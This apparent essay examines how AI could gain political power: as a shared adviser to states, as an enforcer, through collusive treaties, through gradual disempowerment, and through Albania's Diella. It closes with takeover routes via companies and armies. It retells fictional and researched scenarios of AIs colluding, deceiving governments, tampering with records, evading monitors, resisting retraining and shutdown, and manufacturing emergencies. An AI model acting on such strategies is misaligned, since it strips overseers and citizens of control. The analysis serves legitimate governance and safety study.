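Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. In his view, states lose more by fighting each other as weapons become more destructive, and people and states that are denied equal treatment keep struggling for recognition, so any arrangement that denies it is unstable. He expected the world to pass through looser forms, including collective security, until it reached the only stable one, a common monopoly on organised violence. States could keep their own forces if a common procedure could command them, and no leader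 would need the final say, so Wendt's world state might look much like a strong confederacy.

The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected that this leaves out human choice, since leaders can see where a process is heading and refuse to go there. Realists add that a powerful state has little reason to put its army under anyone else's command. States might also satisfy the desire for standing by recognising one another as equals, without forming a world state. The number of sovereign states has not been shrinking either, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 now.

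Ordinary politics therefore gives little reason to expect a world state soon. But many governments would join a union that handled only electricity or arms inspections, and an AI could do great harm through one. Fear of AI might also lead governments to form a union. In the best-known scenarios, superhuman AI arrives first, and governments then rush to build common institutions to deal with it.

### An AI that advises most members

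Dutch deputies had to refer important matters back to their provinces, and foreign diplomats learned to lobby the provinces and cities one at a time. In 1726, this lobbying delayed a treaty by a year. An AI invited to advise a union's member states would have the same access to each of them.

If most members' foreign ministries used the same AI system to summarise proposals, draft replies and predict what other governments would accept, the system could influence negotiations without lying. It could put one option first, leave out an objection, or let each of two governments know that the other was nearly ready to agree. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an AI called Agent-5 does this inside the US government. It tells officials what a particular senator is interested in and suggests that working with her might win her support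 for their agenda.

In a sequel, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned AI called Agent-4 uses the tactic on whole countries. The United States shuts it down, but it has already copied itself abroad, and it writes to the leaders of several dozen nations. It tells them that the Americans shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, promises that they can unplug it at any time, and mentions to some that it could help their careers. Over a dozen governments, including those of India and Brazil, begin using it.

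The United States makes a rival offer of a share of its computing power and access to its best model in return for inspections. Many countries accept. They avoid a rogue AI adviser by depending on an American one, which is safer in the story only because it happens to be well aligned.

A simple calculation shows how much difference a shared adviser could make. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real union. Nine members vote on a harmful proposal that needs six votes, and each member has a 0.2 chance of accepting it. If they judge independently, the chance that it passes is

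P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. This comes to about 0.3 percent. If all nine instead follow the same AI, and the AI has a 0.2 chance of recommending the proposal, it passes 20 percent of the time, about 65 times as often. The risk is already at its highest when six members use the shared adviser:

| Members that follow the shared adviser | Chance that the proposal passes |
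|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Three | 2.0% |
| Four | 5.3% |
| Five | 11.8% |
| Six or more | 20% |

Real governments share allies, news sources and economic doctrines, so their judgments are never fully independent and 0.3 percent is too low a baseline. A good adviser might also make fewer mistakes than the officials it assists, but in this example it would make the union safer only if it recommended the harmful proposal less than 0.3 percent of the time. A careful and well-aligned system might manage that. A misaligned system's bad advice, however, would not be random. It could give sound advice for years and save its influence for the vote that mattered to its goals.

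Stopping a proposal takes less influence than passing one. In a union of nine members where proposals need six votes, four captured members can block anything. *The Federalist 22* argues that a foreign power trying to prevent a decision has fewer people to bribe when the decision needs two thirds of the votes than when it needs a simple majority. Delaware and Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the American population, had several times brought Congress to a halt. An AI that already held a post in the union might need only enough influence to block its own removal.

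### An AI that monitors and enforces

Weak unions tend to rely on others to enforce their decisions. When a crowd in the German city of Donauwörth attacked an abbot who had special rights there, the Empire put the city under a ban and appointed the Duke of Bavaria to enforce it. He arrived with ten thousand troops, revived an old family claim and kept the city for himself. Even the Swiss cantons, which had a respected system of neutral judges, signed a treaty in 1683 under which Victor Amadeus of Savoy would use force, if necessary, against a canton that defied a settlement.

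Members might give an AI this work because they distrust it less than they distrust one another. The Dutch had a similar reason to tolerate the Stadtholder, a hereditary prince who commanded the union's troops, chose its officers and held office in several provinces. Madison and Hamilton quote the French writer Abbé de Mably, who believed the Dutch union could not have survived without the Stadtholder. A union of forty states could come to depend just as much on an AI that stopped its members from cheating one another.

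An AI would first gain power over the union by supplying it with information. Hamilton observed that when a state failed to pay its share, the union often could not tell whether the state was unwilling or unable to pay. Whoever answers that question largely decides who gets punished. An AI that read meters, bank records and satellite images would answer such questions constantly, and it could set two members against each other with one false accusation, without giving any order.

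In a confederacy, a member government can defeat a measure by doing nothing or by pretending to carry it out. An AI that could close a valve or freeze an account itself would remove this protection, because no local official would have the chance to delay. Hamilton wanted the union to act on citizens directly so that a state would have to resist openly or not at all. He thought this safe because independent judges and an alert public could tell lawful authority from usurpation. An AI enforcer could give a confederacy the same direct reach without the judges.

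None of this follows if the AI only monitors. Without control over pumps, drones or money, it has to persuade people to act on its reports, and they can ask for a second opinion. The forty-state league got into trouble because it put one system in charge of inspections, the grid and the payroll.

### An AI-run state as a member

Philip of Macedon was an outsider to the Amphictyonic Council until its members quarrelled. The people of Phocis had ploughed land sacred to Apollo and refused to pay the fine. Athens and Sparta backed them. Thebes took the council's side but was weaker, so it asked for help from Philip, who had been secretly encouraging the quarrel. According to Madison and Hamilton, he bribed popular leaders in several cities, used their votes to get a seat on the council, and then took control of the whole confederacy.

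An AI could reach a similar position if it gained control of one country, whether by a coup or because officials gradually left decisions to it, and that country belonged to a union or applied to join. The country need not be large, since under equal voting a tiny state counts as much as a big one. An AI looking for a blocking minority would therefore start with the members that were cheapest to win over. Publius thought elected officials were easy to bribe because they can gain more by betraying a republic than they lose as citizens of it. France and England had openly bought the rival parties in Sweden.

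Companies cannot normally join a union of states, but they might sit beside governments on a body that oversees AI. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, technology executives and US officials share control of the leading AI system through an Oversight Committee. In the sequel, the closest US allies get limited voting rights on a similar committee. If an AI already made the real decisions at one of those companies, the company's executive would vote as the AI decided.

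Kant's requirement that every member be a republic would exclude a state that an AI governed openly. It would do much less to keep out a state that still held elections but whose ministers did whatever an AI recommended. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, human leaders go on holding meetings and signing papers after their work has become a charade.

Still, a seat on a council does not give a state control of it. Philip had an army as well as a vote, and a small AI-run state with neither soldiers nor allies would get only information, a platform and a share in a possible veto. The strongest member is more worrying. In *AI 2027*'s second ending, a world government bears the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control, much as Athens and Sparta controlled the leagues they led. The American AI obeys a small group of people, so humans still govern, by means of AI.

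### A treaty that the AIs write for themselves

A party that helps write a union's founding rules may never need to take control of the union later. Foreign powers dictated the Peace of Westphalia at the end of the Thirty Years' War, and its articles became part of the German Empire's constitution. Madison and Hamilton add that the Empire's neighbours wanted to keep it weak and would have opposed any reform that strengthened it.

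Both endings of *AI 2027* contain a treaty like this. In the darker one, the American Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned and secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military about the other side's weapons, and an arms race follows. In 2029 the two AIs propose to end it by having both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The replacement takes place under international monitoring, but Consensus-1 has inherited its designers' distorted goals and has no rival. It cures diseases, ends poverty and lets people think the alignment problem is solved. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories.

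In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its owners and only the Chinese one is misaligned. DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and offers to betray the Chinese government. They divide up the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to the stronger American side, and draft a public peace treaty as a decoy. Consensus-1 will enforce both the public treaty and the secret one, despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. New chips will run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. About two years later, the Chinese government falls after China's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress protests.

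AI Futures' sequel uses the same plot device with three AIs. Two of them are misaligned, and they take three quarters of outer space and leave the rest to the United States and its allies. Most of the governments that sign the resulting arms-control treaty don't know about this division.

These invented stories show a weakness in treaty inspection. Inspectors can confirm that every chip in both countries runs Consensus-1, but that check doesn't reveal the system's goals. If the treaty has a hidden purpose, strict inspection protects that purpose too. The stories are not evidence of how probable such a treaty is.

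For the plot to work, the AIs have to make a bargain that each can rely on, build it into a successor's goals and get the design past every human expert. Even in the sequel, they are not entirely sure that they have succeeded. Both governments also have to let AI systems design their own replacement, which is the easiest step for humans to refuse. The governments could use AI in the negotiations and still leave enforcement to people with simpler tools. The sequel illustrates this with the first few months, before the new chips exist, when the signatories shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining processors. Human inspectors can check both measures by looking, but the economy suffers badly, so governments would be under pressure to accept a more convenient enforcer.

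Kokotajlo found the sequel's sudden upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but took the pattern seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. These exercises are weak evidence, since participants may already share the organisers' ideas about how AI would behave.

### Vetoes, exit, rival advisers and delay

The most obvious defence that a union has and a unitary state lacks is the veto, but it works only if some member has its own reason to use it. If the nine-member union required unanimity, independent members would pass the harmful proposal about once in two million votes, while members with the same adviser would still pass it 20 percent of the time.

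Vetoes also protect decisions the union has already made, including a decision to appoint an AI. One remedy is to appoint it for a fixed term. Renewal would need six votes, so any four members with doubts could end the appointment. But this works only if the AI stops when its term ends, and the AI in the forty-state league ignored the vote against it.

Members' freedom to leave a union depends in practice on what they can still do without it. A country that has closed its own power stations cannot easily leave a shared grid. In *AI 2027*, once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty and attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. An attacker can also benefit when members leave. The Romans broke up the Achaean League, the best-governed of the Greek unions, partly by telling its cities that membership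 violated their sovereignty. An AI that could not take control of a union might persuade its members to leave one by one.

Using rival AI advisers would reduce the risk of shared error. If three independent AIs each advised three of the nine members, the harmful proposal would pass 10.4 percent of the time instead of 20, because at least two of the AIs would have to recommend it. If the vote also had to be unanimous, the figure would fall to 0.8 percent. These figures assume that the AIs err independently, but AIs trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

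Rival AIs might also collude. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal instead of warning anybody. In the more hopeful sequel, the US government orders two rival systems to examine each other, and the honest one correctly concludes that the other is dangerous. The dishonest one has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on its accuser, so the experts cannot be certain, but the evidence is enough for the President to order a shutdown. A rival adviser can therefore be useful without proving its case, if people are willing to act on a reasonable suspicion.

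Slow procedure gives people time to form that suspicion, but it tends to fail in emergencies. The German legislature debated military preparations for so long that the enemy could be in the field before it agreed on them. Dutch deputies sometimes ignored their own constitution, as in 1688, when they risked execution by concluding a treaty without authority. Madison and Hamilton suspected that tyranny had arisen more often when a weak constitution led people to seize extra powers in a crisis than when people made full use of broad legal powers.

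An AI that wanted more authority would therefore have a reason to cause emergencies. Philip stirred up the quarrel he was later invited to settle. In the sequel, Agent-4 helps hackers and terrorist groups, and some of the governments they attack then ask it to run their cyberdefence and help their police.

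## Could governments hand political power to AI without meaning to?

Governments could give AI systems more and more of their work for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival, until ministers and voters kept their formal roles but had little power. An AI that wanted more authority could also cause an emergency and wait for governments to ask for help, but this gradual handover might make that unnecessary.

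*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could gradually lose political power to AI even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### Why states serve their people

People influence a government partly by voting, protesting and going to court, and partly by supplying things it cannot do without. Even a dictator needs workers, tax collectors and guards. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

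The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers pays for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that in South Korea and Taiwan, the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations.

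AI could remove these needs one at a time. Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year in taxes, 80 billion of it from taxes on work. A strike that halves the taxes on work costs it 40 percent of its revenue. AI companies then grow until the other taxes bring in 720 billion, while people earn and pay the same as before. The same strike now costs the government 5 percent of its revenue. The government could wait out a strike that would once have forced it to negotiate, even though nobody has become poorer or lost the right to vote.

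A state also depends on its population for soldiers and police. If it mistreats the people they come from, it risks a coup, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks if the government could control these systems. Claude Opus 4.8 gave false labels to protect refusals of mass surveillance, which suggests that an automated police force might sometimes refuse too, but a government could keep looking until it found a system that obeyed.

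The law would also change. Officials and judges now use discretion when they apply a rule to a particular person. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the rules could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI to tell them what they were allowed to do.

### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

A government that foresaw all this might still hand power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on humans for defence, economic development and regulation to fall behind states that give more power to AI. AI administrators could also work all night, cost less in the long run and apply a policy the same way in every office. A ruler who distrusts the civil service might like them because they would not build power bases of their own.

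People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but economic change also affects the state. For example, freight companies might replace their drivers and clerks with AI, then spend some of the extra profit on lobbying against rules that would slow the change. The former drivers would have less to spend and could no longer strike. Some of them might get news or companionship from AI systems and not want the government to restrict those either. If the government then loosened its rules, more firms would automate, and the companies would have more money for lobbying.

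If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will be better off, but they will rely more on the state and it will rely less on them. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem in culture. Officials with the power to block manipulative AI content could protect public debate from companies, but they would also gain control over it. Giving voters more direct power would leave the state more exposed to whatever had shaped their opinions.

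In a mild outcome, crime and petty corruption would fall, services would improve and elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. In a severe one, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance or a security risk, while AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

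### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account the feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation that AI will soon replace people could cause an upheaval before any AI is able to replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it or send countries in different directions.

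Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that a company or country that holds back will lose ground to one that doesn't. The strength of this argument depends on how much automation is worth. If replacing officials saves a few percent, a country can afford to keep them, just as countries now pay for juries and parliaments when there are cheaper ways to reach a decision. But a country would probably need an agreement with its rivals to hold back if automated states grow several times faster than others.

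Opposition is also likely to work best early, while people's labour still matters and they can strike. But at that stage, the benefits of AI may be much easier to see than the loss of influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but those who want to keep humans in charge could lose.

Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources, are the nearest real test of the tax argument. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a government can become less responsive to citizens whose taxes it does not need. Political scientists disagree about whether resource income has this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

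Established institutions may therefore outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, which is encouraging for any democracy that automates. But Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and police, and no oil state shows what a government would do if it needed no people at all.

### Delegation so far

Courts and welfare offices have already let software influence decisions about people's liberty and income. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The developer kept the program's workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and ruled that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, thinks this distinction can last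 as long as judges are able to form their own view. Deferring to COMPAS would have been unwise anyway, since later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers given very little information.

Australia's welfare agency used a much cruder automated system, later known as Robodebt, that spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across every fortnight. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the agency demanded money back. People with irregular work received bills for debts they did not owe and had to prove the calculation wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "neither fair nor legal". Officials kept all their formal authority but stopped checking individual cases. After legal challenges, the scheme ended and the government repaid people, so ordinary courts and politics could still correct the mistake, though slowly.

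In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and argue that some AI systems are already centres of power, alongside people, states and companies. They point to systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the information people see. The considerable influence of these systems is weaker than political power, because a bank can replace loan software it dislikes and a legislature can forbid the bank to use it.

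### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system a higher political title than any of these. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for government services. On 11 September that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister. *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025) reported that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". Firstpost reported that ministries would hand over this work gradually, and that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight would remain.

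Albania has long had corruption in public contracts, and it has to reduce it to join the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030. Rama told a reporter that fair dealing is difficult in a small country where everyone is related. This made an AI minister appealing, since it has no relatives.

On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. DW reported that a figure appeared on the chamber's screens and a synthetic voice asked members to judge it "not by my origin, but by my function". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that they then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Rama kept direct responsibility for the virtual minister.

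Diella's work was much more modest than its title. In *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* (January 2026), the New York Times reporter Jakes described a system that helped citizens apply for government services online, which removed some opportunities for officials to ask for bribes. It was supposed to start summarising bids for contracts soon and assessing which bidder was best qualified. Nobody could measure how much corruption it had prevented.

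By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that had built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages Diella and the rest of the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), an anti-corruption operation led to measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, who were placed under house arrest.

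*Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) summarises a later, longer account by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. By mid-August 2026 the director and deputy director faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Tirana Times (2026) reported that on 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group.

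Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations OCCRP reported do not go that far, since Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But they raise a more general worry that the people who run an AI minister could program it to ignore evidence or feed it false data. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, told Jakes that the scepticism was understandable but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

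The actor Anila Bisha sued the government over the use of her image and voice for the minister, Diella. She claims she never agreed to it, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). The government denies misusing them.

None of this stopped the plans to use AI in procurement, but the timetable is unclear. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister for the economy and innovation, expected its use to begin that autumn. An undated government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn 2027. It also announces six months of technical support for the state's central purchasing body from UNOPS, the UN agency for project services. On 17 November, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video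 message, according to Kalemi's (2026) report for the public broadcaster, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

Fourteen months after the announcement, Diella had given speeches and helped people with forms, but the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. People still governed Albania, partly through an avatar. The loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably attract much less attention, because a human minister could keep the office and the salary while signing whatever ranking of bids the software produced.

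### Would voters accept AI in government?

A government is more likely to delegate power if voters do not mind. For *European Tech Insights*, published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they supported reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of British respondents and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some supporters may simply have had a low opinion of politicians.

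In an experiment for *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought the politicians alone were the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians with AI no worse than politicians without it on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

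If those attitudes are typical, people would resist an openly announced AI government but might not resist a gradual increase in AI assistance. There may be no clear point at which assistance becomes control, so governments might never ask voters whether they still approve.

### Can chatbots change political opinions?

Voters could also change their opinions after talking with the AI systems they are supposed to judge. Two large studies from 2025 measured how much such conversations can change people's opinions.

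Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and stated their opinions before and after. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less. In the most persuasive setting, opinions moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their replies, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

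In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for political advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate.

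These are large effects for politics, but the participants had agreed to talk with the chatbots. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents can use chatbots too. The researchers also told the models which side to take, so the experiments are better evidence of what a party or company could do with AI than of any political aim in the models. Persuasion directed by a party or company may still be enough for gradual disempowerment, since the companies that sell AI to governments also run the chatbots and have an interest in what voters think about AI in government.

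### Would rule by a competent AI be wrong?

Suppose a government avoids accidents and openly proposes giving authority to an AI that does the job better than any human could. Rost examines a cautious version of this. The AI is far more capable than any human institution, but its authority covers only a defined area, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and they have to renew it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do what its mandate requires. The forty-state league described at the beginning would have wanted something like this.

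Rost tests the proposal against six conditions drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and would reject it for failing any one of them.

| Condition | What it asks | The difficulty with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for a decision? | The reasoning may exceed human understanding |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what happened, demand an explanation and impose a penalty? | They may be unable to evaluate the explanation or enforce the penalty |
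| Corrigibility | Can people correct the AI or shut it down? | It may be able to defeat the controls |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | It can interfere with them at will, even if it never does |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | It outperforms them at nearly everything, so its remit tends to grow |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Everything may depend on a single system |

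Rost considers accountability and corrigibility partly technical problems that better research might solve. Better institutions could help with subsidiarity and resilience, for example by using several AIs that check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, because existing theories are based on the assumption that rulers and subjects have broadly similar minds.

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes systems that are kept secret from systems that people cannot understand. COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical program whose owner would not reveal how it worked, a problem that disclosure would have solved. Citizens might be unable to judge a superintelligence even if it published every step of its reasoning. If its developers restricted it to arguments people could follow, it might lose the abilities that made it worth appointing.

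The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has power to interfere in their lives that they can't control. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master is gentle. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who had no practical means of opposing it.

With a superintelligence, these safeguards would also tend to fail together, because each depends on overseers who can tell whether the system is doing well. By contrast, a central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time.

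Limits on the AI's powers might not last either. If it succeeded in one area, legislatures could vote to give it another. It might also exceed its authority in a crisis and receive approval afterwards because it had helped. In 458 BC the Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after dealing with a military emergency in sixteen days, although he could have held office for six months. Roman dictators depended on the good opinion of other Romans, and Rost doubts that such social pressure would restrain a superintelligence.

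A critic could say that Rost's test is unfair to AI, because conditions taken from democratic theory are bound to exclude a ruler that nobody can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions; central banks, for instance, largely meet the condition of accountability. This only partly answers the objection, because a test can distinguish well between human institutions and still be unfair to an AI. Rost also replies, more convincingly, that when an AI fails a condition, people should ask whether the fault lies with the AI or with the condition.

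Those who would welcome AI rule think some of the conditions are wrong. They judge a government by its results, and human governments have started wars, taken bribes and let people starve. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has ever had the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have both. Someone who lives under a corrupt police force is already dominated every day, and may reasonably prefer an honest machine to a human official they could in theory vote out.

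Supporters of AI rule could draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A patient can trust a good doctor without understanding the biochemistry. By the same argument, citizens would not need to understand an AI's reasoning as long as they could check its record.

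Rost considers the argument from results the strongest one for AI government, but thinks the results are hard to measure. An AI in charge of public health might report that illness had fallen by a third. Somebody would still have to decide whether that figure captures what people mean by health, and whether illness would have fallen anyway. If only the AI can answer those questions, its record is no longer independent evidence that it governs well. The philosopher David Estlund adds that expertise does not give anyone the right to command. A doctor, for example, may know what a patient should eat without having the authority to impose that diet.

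The argument from results is most convincing for tasks that people could take back from an AI and whose results they can see for themselves. Passengers can tell whether the trains are running even if an AI writes the timetable. The argument is much weaker for war, criminal punishment or the distribution of wealth, where people disagree about what a good result would be. It is also a weak reason to grant power permanently, because a human ruler chosen by mistake will eventually die, but an AI could remain in office indefinitely.

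## Could an AI seize power by force or deception?

An AI that controlled the systems an army depends on could take power even from a government that would never appoint an AI for life. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, described in 2026 how this might happen, starting with disobedient agents inside an AI company. Steckler, who once commanded a US military company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, quotes Cotra's account in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) and argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety believe.

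### From an AI company to an army

In Cotra's account, a group of agents runs inside the company without permission and compromises the software meant to find and remove it. The company keeps supplying computing power and training more capable models, which the group recruits. As employees hand over more of their work, the group gains control of the company's operations and the development of its future systems. By then governments and armies may depend completely on those systems, which would let the group seize "hard power", the ability to compel people by physical force.

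To gain a foothold in a company, AI agents need a goal that outlasts their assigned tasks. An agent that only aims for a good score on today's test has no use for a foothold next month. The agents also have to cooperate and stay hidden from monitoring software and curious employees. In August 2026, Cotra thought the best agents would probably be able to establish such a foothold within six months. This forecast concerns ability, and the evidence about motive is weaker. Zhou and Ackerman, for instance, found that models worked no harder for outcomes they preferred.

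The group then has to survive each change of model. The company trains every new model for its own purposes, so the older agents must either influence that training or win the new model over afterwards. If a single model reported them, the plan could end. The experiments in which models protected one another from shutdown make such loyalty easier to imagine, but those models did not have to sustain a conspiracy for months.

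To control the whole company, the group would also need staff to stop checking important work themselves, or to check it only with tools the group had already compromised. Outside auditors would have to miss the problem too.

So far the agents have relied on deception. To turn control of a company into control of a country, they need armies to rely on that company's models at the right moment and to have no working substitute. An army that bought models from three suppliers, or could still fight without any of them, would suffer a serious failure, but the agents would not control it. They would also need people to obey them or be unable to resist.

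### Why armies might come to depend on AI

An army might accept being dependent on AI because its rivals already are. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars once criminals have them. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, police might need their own drones and AI surveillance to prevent murders. Cotra expects the same pressure to make every army wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

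An arms race would speed this up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States and China could each be overtaken, stumble into war, or lose control of AI. States in a race develop military AI faster and automate more of their forces, which leaves commanders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that fears its officers will be too slow then has a reason to let AI decide, perhaps even whether to launch nuclear weapons.

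Several countries have given assurances that seem to rule out delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating these decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. But an AI might also overlook something that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might manipulate it.

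It would also be hard to tell who was winning the race. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, so both sides might expect to win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

A state falling behind might attack its rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would hesitate, partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and partly because many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same disbelief could lead them to underestimate a rogue AI.

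Armed forces already use AI for staff work. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a system at Nellis Air Force Base that was tasked in 2025 with building courses of action, normally a job for military planners. In August 2026, NATO announced that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Headquarters staff had used it in exercises to follow events and make decisions. Pentagon systems are also built on companies' publicly released models, and *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that rivals can copy the logic of these models without breaking into the Pentagon.

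In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly began planning a response, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, and AI had helped to prepare the report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. An AI that wanted a confrontation could try to cause one through a false report, without controlling any weapons. But nothing suggests that the AI intended this mistake, and people remained in command of the ships.

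### A stop order that fails

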